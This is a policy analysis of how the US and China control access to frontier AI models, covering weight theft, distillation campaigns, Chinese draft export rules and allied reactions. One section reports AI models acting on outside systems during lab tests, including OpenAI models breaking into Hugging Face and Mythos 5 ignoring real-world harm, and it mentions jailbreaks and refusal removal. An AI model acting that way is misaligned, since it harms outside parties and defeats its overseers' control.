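A thief who copies the weights has the whole model permanently, and the developer can't filter the copy's answers or see what it is doing. Cutting off customers does nothing to prevent this theft, because the developer still has the weights, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

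The size of a model's weights offers little protection against theft. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes, and the hackers who broke into Mercor took about four. A frontier developer can guard its weights much more closely than Mercor guarded its files, and can watch for large transfers. A thief also needs a data centre to run the model, so theft is mainly an option for states. Withholding a model may make stealing it more attractive to them, because they can no longer buy access to it under a false name.

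Officials and journalists sometimes describe distillation as theft, but it gives a rival less than stealing a model's weights would. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about Chinese distillation campaigns, and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks. But Kratsios said that the people behind the campaigns could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Someone who stole the weights could do so. Outsiders might not hear of such a theft, since neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce it.

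### Distillation

A laboratory that distils a stronger model mainly wants the reasoning the model writes before it answers, because a weaker model can learn from it how to reach a result. American developers hide or summarise this reasoning, and distillers try to extract it with deceptive prompts.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. Its counts for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges.

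| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved. Some of the exchanges were used only to grade or clean training data. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the gains from the earlier campaigns "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely.

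Withholding seems to have protected Mythos from distillation. Anthropic says every distillation campaign targeted models on general sale and it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Millions of suspicious requests would be much easier to spot among about a hundred approved organisations than among the general public.

But distillers may not need Mythos itself. Anthropic says its experiments show that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled one. Anthropic said in a June letter seen by Reuters that distillation was helping China towards Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and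 Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If Anthropic is right, a government that withholds only the best model leaves much of the distillation route open.

Distillers can also respond to safeguards on one model by switching to another. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but according to Anthropic it gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

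A ban on Chinese users would have added little, since Anthropic already refused to serve them. Chinese laboratories used networks of resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and most of the 5,380 accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it could do without an account. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was therefore using an American model without knowing it.

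OpenAI reported a smaller campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the operators had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

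### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government has made the strongest accusations. CyberScoop reported that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. Kratsios had made a similar charge in July.

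Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers thought evidence for the charge was lacking, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

On 27 July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected Kratsios's charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. It did not mention fraudulent accounts, which are the main difference between the alleged campaigns and ordinary distillation.

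The ministry's argument about timing has some force here. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July, before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. In that time, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Fable's answers could have helped improve a nearly finished model, but they are unlikely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. OpenAI's campaign peaked more than a week after the announcement, so most of it came too late to contribute to Kimi K3. Older Claude and GPT models could have contributed much more because they had been available for longer.

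This fits Kyle Chan's point to VOA that efforts to stop distillation affect interim releases sooner than new flagships. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, which refines a model that already has its basic abilities. Klein says distillation lets a rival copy the results of reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, and that controls on chips and weights do not stop this.

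### Independent development

An order withholding an American model can't stop engineers elsewhere from building their own, and it may encourage them to. Once Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, every rival knew that such a model was possible, and countries that couldn't buy it had more reason to pay for an alternative. The Woodward and Rogoyski paper cites a leaked 2023 Google memo, which argued that frontier laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing that would permanently stop a competitor from overtaking them.

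Much of the necessary knowledge also moves with people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford estimate that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If an order locks foreign staff out of their own employer's models, more of them may take their skills elsewhere.

The US government can slow independent development by restricting access to computing power. It tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its chip controls to some overseas data centres. But the November rule came within months of the companies strengthening their defences against distillation. If Chinese releases slow down, it will be hard to tell which change caused it, or how much of the earlier progress was independent.

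### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once a Chinese laboratory has built a strong model, however it did so, it may publish the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, with a deadline of 27 July for publishing the weights. Until they were published, Moonshot controlled access to the model, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to stop the release. British and American testers published their assessment on 23 July, which left about four days to act on it before the deadline.

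Moonshot cannot monitor the requests of people who run their own copies of Kimi K3, or cut off their access. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it can add a new classifier for all its customers at once. Moonshot can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one and train it further to remove its refusals.

A government can still make an open model harder to use. Kimi K3 needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people will use it through a company that hosts it. The United States could order American companies to stop hosting it, which would inconvenience casual criminals but not a foreign state with its own data centres. Such an order would also hurt American businesses. The Chinese ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

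### Harm from inside the laboratory

All these routes lead from the developer to an outside user, but a model can also do harm while the developer or an approved tester is running it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of the company's own tests, and Anthropic has reported three cases of its own. Mythos 5, which the public could not use, also acted on outside systems during a UK AISI test that month. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

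An export licence or a list of approved customers would not have prevented these incidents, because none of them involved a sale to the wrong person. Withholding a powerful model may add to this risk if staff then spend longer testing it before release. Testers often switch off safeguards, so a model may be less restricted in the laboratory than after release.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and complain that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. A government that wants to prevent such accidents has to check how developers isolate their tests, who monitors them and how quickly someone can stop one. These checks slow testing, including testing of the safeguards that might make a release safe.

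### Which routes a government can narrow

Closing one route helps less when the others are still open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would need an average of 12 months to get an equivalent of a withheld model by independent development, 24 by distillation and 60 by stealing the weights. If the routes are independent and each route's chance of success stays the same from month to month, the rival's total chance of success each month is roughly 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/60, and the average wait is one divided by that sum.

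| Routes still open | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All three | About 7 months |
| Distillation and independent development | 8 months |
| Theft and independent development | 10 months |
| Independent development only | 12 months |

In this example, completely stopping distillation adds three months to the wait, and stopping theft adds one. Even if the government stops both, the wait can't last longer than independent development takes. The government should therefore spend most on the fastest route it can slow. The example treats a distilled model as a full equivalent, which exaggerates the benefit of stopping distillation.

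Governments and developers can fairly easily reduce unauthorised access through accounts by approving fewer organisations and checking how they protect their credentials, but then fewer defenders have the model. To protect weights, a developer has to limit which employees can reach them and control what leaves its servers. This slows research but takes nothing away from customers.

Distillation is harder to stop without hurting legitimate users. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have forced it to find about 30,000 accounts, but it would also have stopped many programmers from working. Anthropic instead asks the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, which affects far fewer people than checking everyone's nationality. These checks do not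 catch a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller.

Washington could also punish the Chinese companies. Beijing has promised "resolute countermeasures" if it does (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have asked policymakers to use targeted measures against unlawful extraction, because developers everywhere use distillation to improve and test their models. The White House has accepted part of this argument. Kratsios defends "legitimate" distillation, while the administration accuses Moonshot of the illegitimate kind (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*).

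The United States would also lose some information. The requests that DeepSeek passed to Claude exposed working credentials for a Russian government database, and Anthropic could see this only because the requests reached its servers.

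## What China has done with its own models

China is the only other country whose companies build frontier models, so how it treats them is the only direct test of the claim that any country would do what the United States did. In 2026 the Chinese government restricted travel by AI specialists and talked to its largest developers about limiting foreign access to their strongest models. In October it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of those models, which would mostly protect the knowledge of how to build them rather than stop foreigners from using them.

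### Specialists, buyers and investors

Some of the earliest measures of 2026 applied to AI specialists. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that certain specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. The requirement applies to people whom government agencies consider strategically important. The report relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how many people this affects.

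An engineer who has helped train a frontier model can tell a foreign employer which methods worked and which failed. The American rule on deemed exports addresses the same risk. But the June order denied foreign staff access to an American laboratory's models, while the Chinese travel limits apply to China's own experts.

Beijing also tightened its control over who owns and finances its AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Manus builds AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. According to Quartz, the deal was worth $2 billion and China's state planning agency forced Meta to reverse it. Officials told Moonshot and several other developers to get approval before accepting American investment.

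The travel limits came to light 17 days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so Beijing had begun to guard its AI industry before Washington withheld a model. None of these measures cut off foreign users' access to a model.

### The talks with developers

In early July Reuters reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released, according to Quartz's summary. Officials also considered treating the theft or unauthorised disclosure of a closed model as a breach of national security law. They had set no timetable and might not adopt any of these measures.

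Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, presented the talks as the latest in a long line of tit-for-tat trade restrictions. The timing fits this view, since the talks began at about the time of the June order, but Chinese legal scholars had discussed similar ideas in May. They proposed a system in which ordinary open-source software would need only registration, intermediate tools would have to pass a security review, and developers would keep the most powerful systems inside China or not release them publicly. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published these conclusions, so the idea had received serious attention before June, though the ministry may not have agreed with it.

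Beijing's worries about Mythos may also have played a part. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that these worries prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, publicly called for a comparable Chinese model. Wanting China to have such a model doesn't imply wanting to keep it from everyone else, so Zhou's call doesn't establish what Beijing would do with one.

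The July talks are the best evidence that China might do the same as the United States, because officials discussed foreigners' access to models as well as the secrets behind them. But the proposal officials made three months later was much narrower.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, in which China dominates world production. According to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

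The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exporting six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide for companies by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the main entries, based on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the international law firm Akin.

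| Subject | Prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection | AI that helps find vulnerabilities |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on its "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agents above set thresholds for planning, using tools or working together |
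| Large models | None | Core technology of models above any of three thresholds |
| Hardware | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

Under the cyber entries, a company could get permission to export a tool that finds security flaws, because the buyer might use it to fix them, but it could not export one that automatically produces and disguises malware. This distinction is easy to make for specialised tools and much harder for a general model that can do both, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

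China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a narrower and more sensitive category. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's lawyers point out that these entries can apply even if the data never leaves China, because they depend on whether the developer used it to train the model. A model trained on important data is exempt from the entry if that data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data (30 billion tokens for a model trained on 30 trillion) and the developer meets several further conditions, such as making sure that the model doesn't reproduce it.

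### Three thresholds for large models

The entry on large models matters most for withholding. It covers the weights, important copies saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training and running a model efficiently. A developer would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests.

The training computation test has a threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure ChinaTalk traces to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to meet that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. If the computation used in the largest run doubled every year, a Chinese model would reach the threshold in a little over two years.

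Under the size test, a model needs at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached this by October: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. They can pass the size test and still fall well short of the computation test because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of itself for each token. A common rule of thumb is

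training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses about 95 billion of them for each token. By this rule, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If the model used all its parameters for each token, about seven trillion tokens would have been enough.

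More models will probably reach the two-trillion-parameter threshold soon. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan already have models of around a trillion parameters or more, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned to develop models with five to ten trillion. But ChinaTalk notes that a company could avoid the rule by keeping its models just below the threshold.

The ranking test covers any model in the global top ten when its developer exports it. The ministries would accept public rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, but they don't say whose rankings count. Rankings often differ, and a place in the top ten for a single quality might be enough. A cheap, widely used model could therefore need a licence even if it is no more dangerous than its competitors.

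Technology that is already public is exempt. Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the size test, but nobody would need a licence to export the weights Moonshot has published. Moonshot would need one to export training code it has kept private. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which a government worried about dangerous models would not want.

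### How the draft treats each route abroad

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers about how the large-model entry would work. The rules would depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so a company could face different rules for different ways of offering the same model abroad.

| How people abroad get a restricted model | What the developer would need |
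|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or other online service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version that runs on their own device | No licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | An automatic licence |
| From servers abroad that the developer owns | Probably an automatic licence |
| From a foreign company's servers | An ordinary licence |

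The ministry says a company with an automatic licence could export almost as soon as it files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that this is clear enough to rely on. He thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services. Its models are still below two trillion parameters, but the ranking test might cover them.

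The ministry's promise not to interfere with online services covers only models in the restricted category. The ministry did not say whether a company could sell hosted access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data. If officials later wanted to keep foreigners from using a hosted model, this omission might give them one legal basis for doing so.

### Registration and the first cases

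The licensing rules are only a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology to foreign owners, licenses it for use abroad, or itself comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

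ChinaTalk found no similar interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The rule on foreign control would have covered the sale of Manus. Under the final rules, a company in that position would need an export licence even if it moved to Singapore.

Companies didn't know at first whether publishing weights online counted as an export. The registration form refers to exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may mean open releases and sharing code within a corporate group. On 22 October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster partly answered the question by saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com.

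Both companies had registered within six days, so the system does not hold up every release. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's lawyers stress that registration is not a licence. Nothing suggests that either company's model alarmed officials, so the case offers little evidence of how Beijing would treat one that did.

Registration gives officials notice before a company publishes a strong model's weights, which they didn't have in the summer. They could then ask the company to wait. But each company has to decide whether its technology is on the list, and the registration form doesn't test what a model can do.

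Companies have to register exports that they began before 16 October but have not completed, so Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises them to check existing licences and joint research for anything they have yet to deliver. On 20 November, Akin still described both the list of technologies and the activities requiring registration as unsettled.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state newspaper's defence of the plan, still called the revisions "proposed" two days after the deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called them proposed. It is dated 3 December, though the firm's lawyers may have written it earlier.

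### What developers changed

Some Chinese developers became more cautious before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights.

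These decisions resemble what the United States did more closely than anything in the draft does. Fable 5 also offered less help with cyber tasks when it returned to the market in July. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology gives Chinese developers a strong reason to weaken a general model, because they could not get a licence for it if officials decided that the ban applied.

But the draft may not explain all of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Alibaba may simply want to earn more from hosted access, and it had kept the weights of some earlier flagship models private, including Qwen3-Max in 2025.

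### Nearly opposite controls

The United States and China have both treated AI models as a matter for export control, but they have controlled almost opposite things.

| | US order of June | Chinese draft of October |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Stopped | Still allowed for restricted models |
| Weights | Licence required for every destination | Licence required above a threshold, automatic for open releases |
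| What triggers the control | The user's nationality or location | Movement of technology out of China |
| Models covered | Two named models | Any model that meets a published test |
| Procedure | A letter to one company, with immediate effect | A public draft, with registration in the meantime |

A German manufacturer that uses AI to check its software, for example, could not use Fable 5 in June. Under the Chinese draft, it could still use even the largest Qwen model through Alibaba's API, but to run a private copy of a model Alibaba had not published, it would have to wait for Alibaba to get a licence.

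The difference partly reflects what each country's companies sell. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so most foreigners can lose only hosted access. Chinese companies have given away many of their models' weights, which leaves them mainly the data, code and experience behind those models to protect.

To prevent misuse, it is more sensible to control the publication of weights, as China's draft does, than access to hosted models, which developers can still monitor. However, the ministry would automatically grant licences to publish weights, even though publication is the hardest kind of export to undo. Unless officials sometimes refuse a licence, the draft would do little to keep a dangerous open-weight model from criminals.

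In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted its unused control on model weights, a month after China proposed one with the same computation threshold. BIS's new control on the remote use of chips applies above the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, calculated from the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese developer that wants to run a large model on its own servers in Malaysia may therefore need US permission for the chips and Chinese permission for the weights.

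### Why Beijing chose these controls

The ministry's main stated reason is misuse, especially attacks with AI-generated malware, and the danger is real. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Fear of misuse explains the proposed ban on malicious-code technology well, but it explains the large-model entry poorly, because the ministry would let companies publish the weights of such models almost immediately.

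A desire to protect intellectual property explains that entry better. Chinese developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and training code to themselves, and a foreign company could get these by buying the developer or hiring its staff. The travel limits, the reversal of the Manus deal and the rule on foreign control all make this harder, and the entries on chip design and computing clusters would too. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has to stop core technologies from leaving.

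The ministry's decision to leave hosted access alone fits this explanation poorly, because foreign laboratories can distil a hosted Chinese model, and the ministry itself complained in July that many American companies do so. Perhaps it thinks China gains more from foreign customers than it loses to distillation. A Chinese developer that is behind also has less to lose from copying, since a foreign laboratory can usually learn more from a better American model.

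Beijing doesn't separate intellectual property from security as sharply as this analysis does. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. If that view prevails, the government might want to keep a capability for its own use, regardless of what happened to the company's secrets.

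Some commentators see the draft as a source of leverage over the United States. Hong Kong outlet HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) says that China used to fear foreigners cutting off its supplies and now has leverage of its own. World Journal's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口 關鍵技術納管* calls the draft a response to American chip controls. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, but it also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Governments that join could lose those easier exports if they fell out with Beijing.

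Leverage is a more convincing explanation for restricting solar technology than for restricting AI models. HK01 notes that Chinese solar companies once exported equipment and know-how that helped create foreign competitors, and China still leads that industry. If Beijing refused to license a new Qwen model, customers could keep using the Chinese weights they already have or pay for an American model. That would be inconvenient and expensive for some of them, but Beijing would have far less power over them than it has over buyers of rare earths. If Beijing refused a license to one country during a trade dispute, that would be much stronger evidence that it wants leverage than the draft is.

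Imitation explains some of the draft's details, such as its computation threshold and lenient treatment of open weights, which resemble those in the AI Diffusion Rule. But officials in Beijing could also have copied the June order by restricting hosted access, as they had apparently discussed in July, and they said explicitly that they would not restrict it.

Most of China's AI measures therefore seem meant to protect know-how, while the proposed ban on malware technology seems to reflect fear of misuse. Officials may well welcome the extra bargaining power, but even without it they would have had good reason to protect their companies' secrets.

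### What a country that is behind can show

China's record so far counts against the strongest version of the claim that any country would do the same. After the United States withheld a model, the Chinese government discussed doing something similar with its own companies, then proposed rules that would let foreigners keep using even China's best models. As of early December, there was no publicly known case of the Chinese government ordering a company to withhold a particular model.

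The argument about leaders and followers would predict this, since a country that is behind loses customers by withholding a model and prevents little harm. The evidence also fits other explanations. Chinese companies need foreign revenue and attention, and officials may not think any current Chinese model is dangerous enough to be worth a fight with its developer. Kimi K3, for example, did far worse than the best American models at writing exploits.

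China hasn't had a model that led the world, so its conduct can't show what it would do with one. Any such model would meet the ranking test in the draft, so its developer would have to ask for a licence before publishing the weights. The ministry could then decide that an automatic licence was no longer appropriate. To stop foreigners from using the model online as well, officials would have to go back on their promise about hosted access or use some other power over the company.

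Chinese officials might face this decision before China takes the lead, if a Chinese company matched Mythos 5 while foreign organisations still couldn't get Mythos 5 itself. Beijing might allow hosted access but stop the company from publishing the weights. That would protect the technology and still let China offer foreigners something they couldn't buy from Anthropic.

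## What other governments have done

Only the United States and China have companies that build frontier models, so the June order showed every other government what losing access to one is like. Their reactions show fairly clearly what they want from Washington, but much less about what they would do with a leading model if they had one.

### The allied response

Five days after the order, G7 leaders had lunch in Évian with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, warned that France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. But SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he thought it a "good thing" that American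 officials saw frontier models as dangerous, and that he wanted to keep such models from authoritarian governments. He mainly objected to Washington treating France like an authoritarian government.

In Britain, Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected to lift the restrictions for everyone rather than for one ally. Lutnick lifted them for everyone two weeks later. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian collection of European reactions, includes a complaint from Al Carns, a British MP, that hospitals had been piloting the model.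 Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so any hospital trial of it must have been at an early stage.

The European Union had more to complain about, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and the order cancelled the offer within days, Chatham House notes. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House instead, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The order shut out even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

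Other leaders were milder. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). India's Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access.

Macron proposed a "trusted partners" scheme. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* says national governments and their cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations for security risks before any received a model. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick, but the summit ended without an agreement. It is unclear how hard they pressed. Macron said he had made a forceful plea to the Americans, but RUSI says the leaders did not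 discuss the directive.

Some Europeans thought the talk of a "kill switch" was exaggerated. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have been misguided but denies that it deliberately targeted Europe. The order's wording supports him, since it treated all foreigners alike. But the effect on a French water company that lost the model was the same whatever Washington's motive.

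### Australia and the Five Eyes

The order also made no exception for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Although these governments share some of their most sensitive secrets with one another, Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States lost access to Mythos.

In November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said this had been a mistake and that Australia and the other partners should get priority access to the best American models. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a partly machine-edited summary of a newspaper report, says she wants a unified "Western stack" of software. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her remarks but said he understood why the Americans were careful about access.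 Neither speaks for a government, so this is a proposal a future Congress might take up, not a change in policy.

Australia is one of a handful of countries Anthropic is considering as a second location for training its models. A training centre would give the Australian government some bargaining power, because Anthropic would need land, electricity and permits there. But Anthropic would still have to obey American orders.

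### Which government tests first

Britain's main bargaining asset is probably its AI Security Institute. The institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, lost access on 12 June, and was testing Mythos 5 by July. In September, US officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the institute sees them.

Such a request leaves the institute free to test a model later, so the damage depends on the length of the delay. Under the June executive order, the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch and the Americans use all 30 days, British testers have 12 days left instead of 42. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, British testers have no time before launch, and any flaw they find will be in a model the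 public is already using.

The institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed that even a short test can be valuable. But a developer that learns of a flaw two days before launch has little time to fix it and may be tempted to launch anyway.

The US government has some reason to want to test models first, since it has authority over the developers, and every extra organisation with an unreleased model is another place it could leak from. But if Britain will get the model anyway, delaying its access reduces that risk for only a few weeks. The two countries' testers could work at the same time, as they did on Kimi K3 in July. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including the United States, would need in a crisis.

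It is not clear how much British testing has suffered. The American framework is unpublished, and in October Conner could not establish whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose its early access altogether.

### Whether any of them would withhold a model

France is the best country to look at because it has Mistral, Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. Mistral announced that it would publish the weights of its Large 4 model in October, but that was a company's decision about a model below the frontier. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years. A country that is behind has little reason to withhold a model, so the absence of a French order to withhold Large 4 is weak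 evidence of what Macron would do with a French equivalent of Mythos.

His words in June are more revealing because he said he wanted to keep frontier models from authoritarian governments and vet everyone else, which is a form of withholding. He would presumably share a French equivalent of Mythos with allies, at least at first, and refuse it to China. Trahan's proposal is similar. This evidence suggests that the allies want to be in the group that has access, and that few of their leaders have argued against restricting access to such a group.

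The evidence on whether Britain would withhold a frontier model is mixed. RUSI describes a consortium, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Companies like these are used to selling under export licences, so their model might well come with restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British consortium, perhaps the same one, that is building a national model with open weights for release in late 2026. The British government could not withhold that model once its weights were public.

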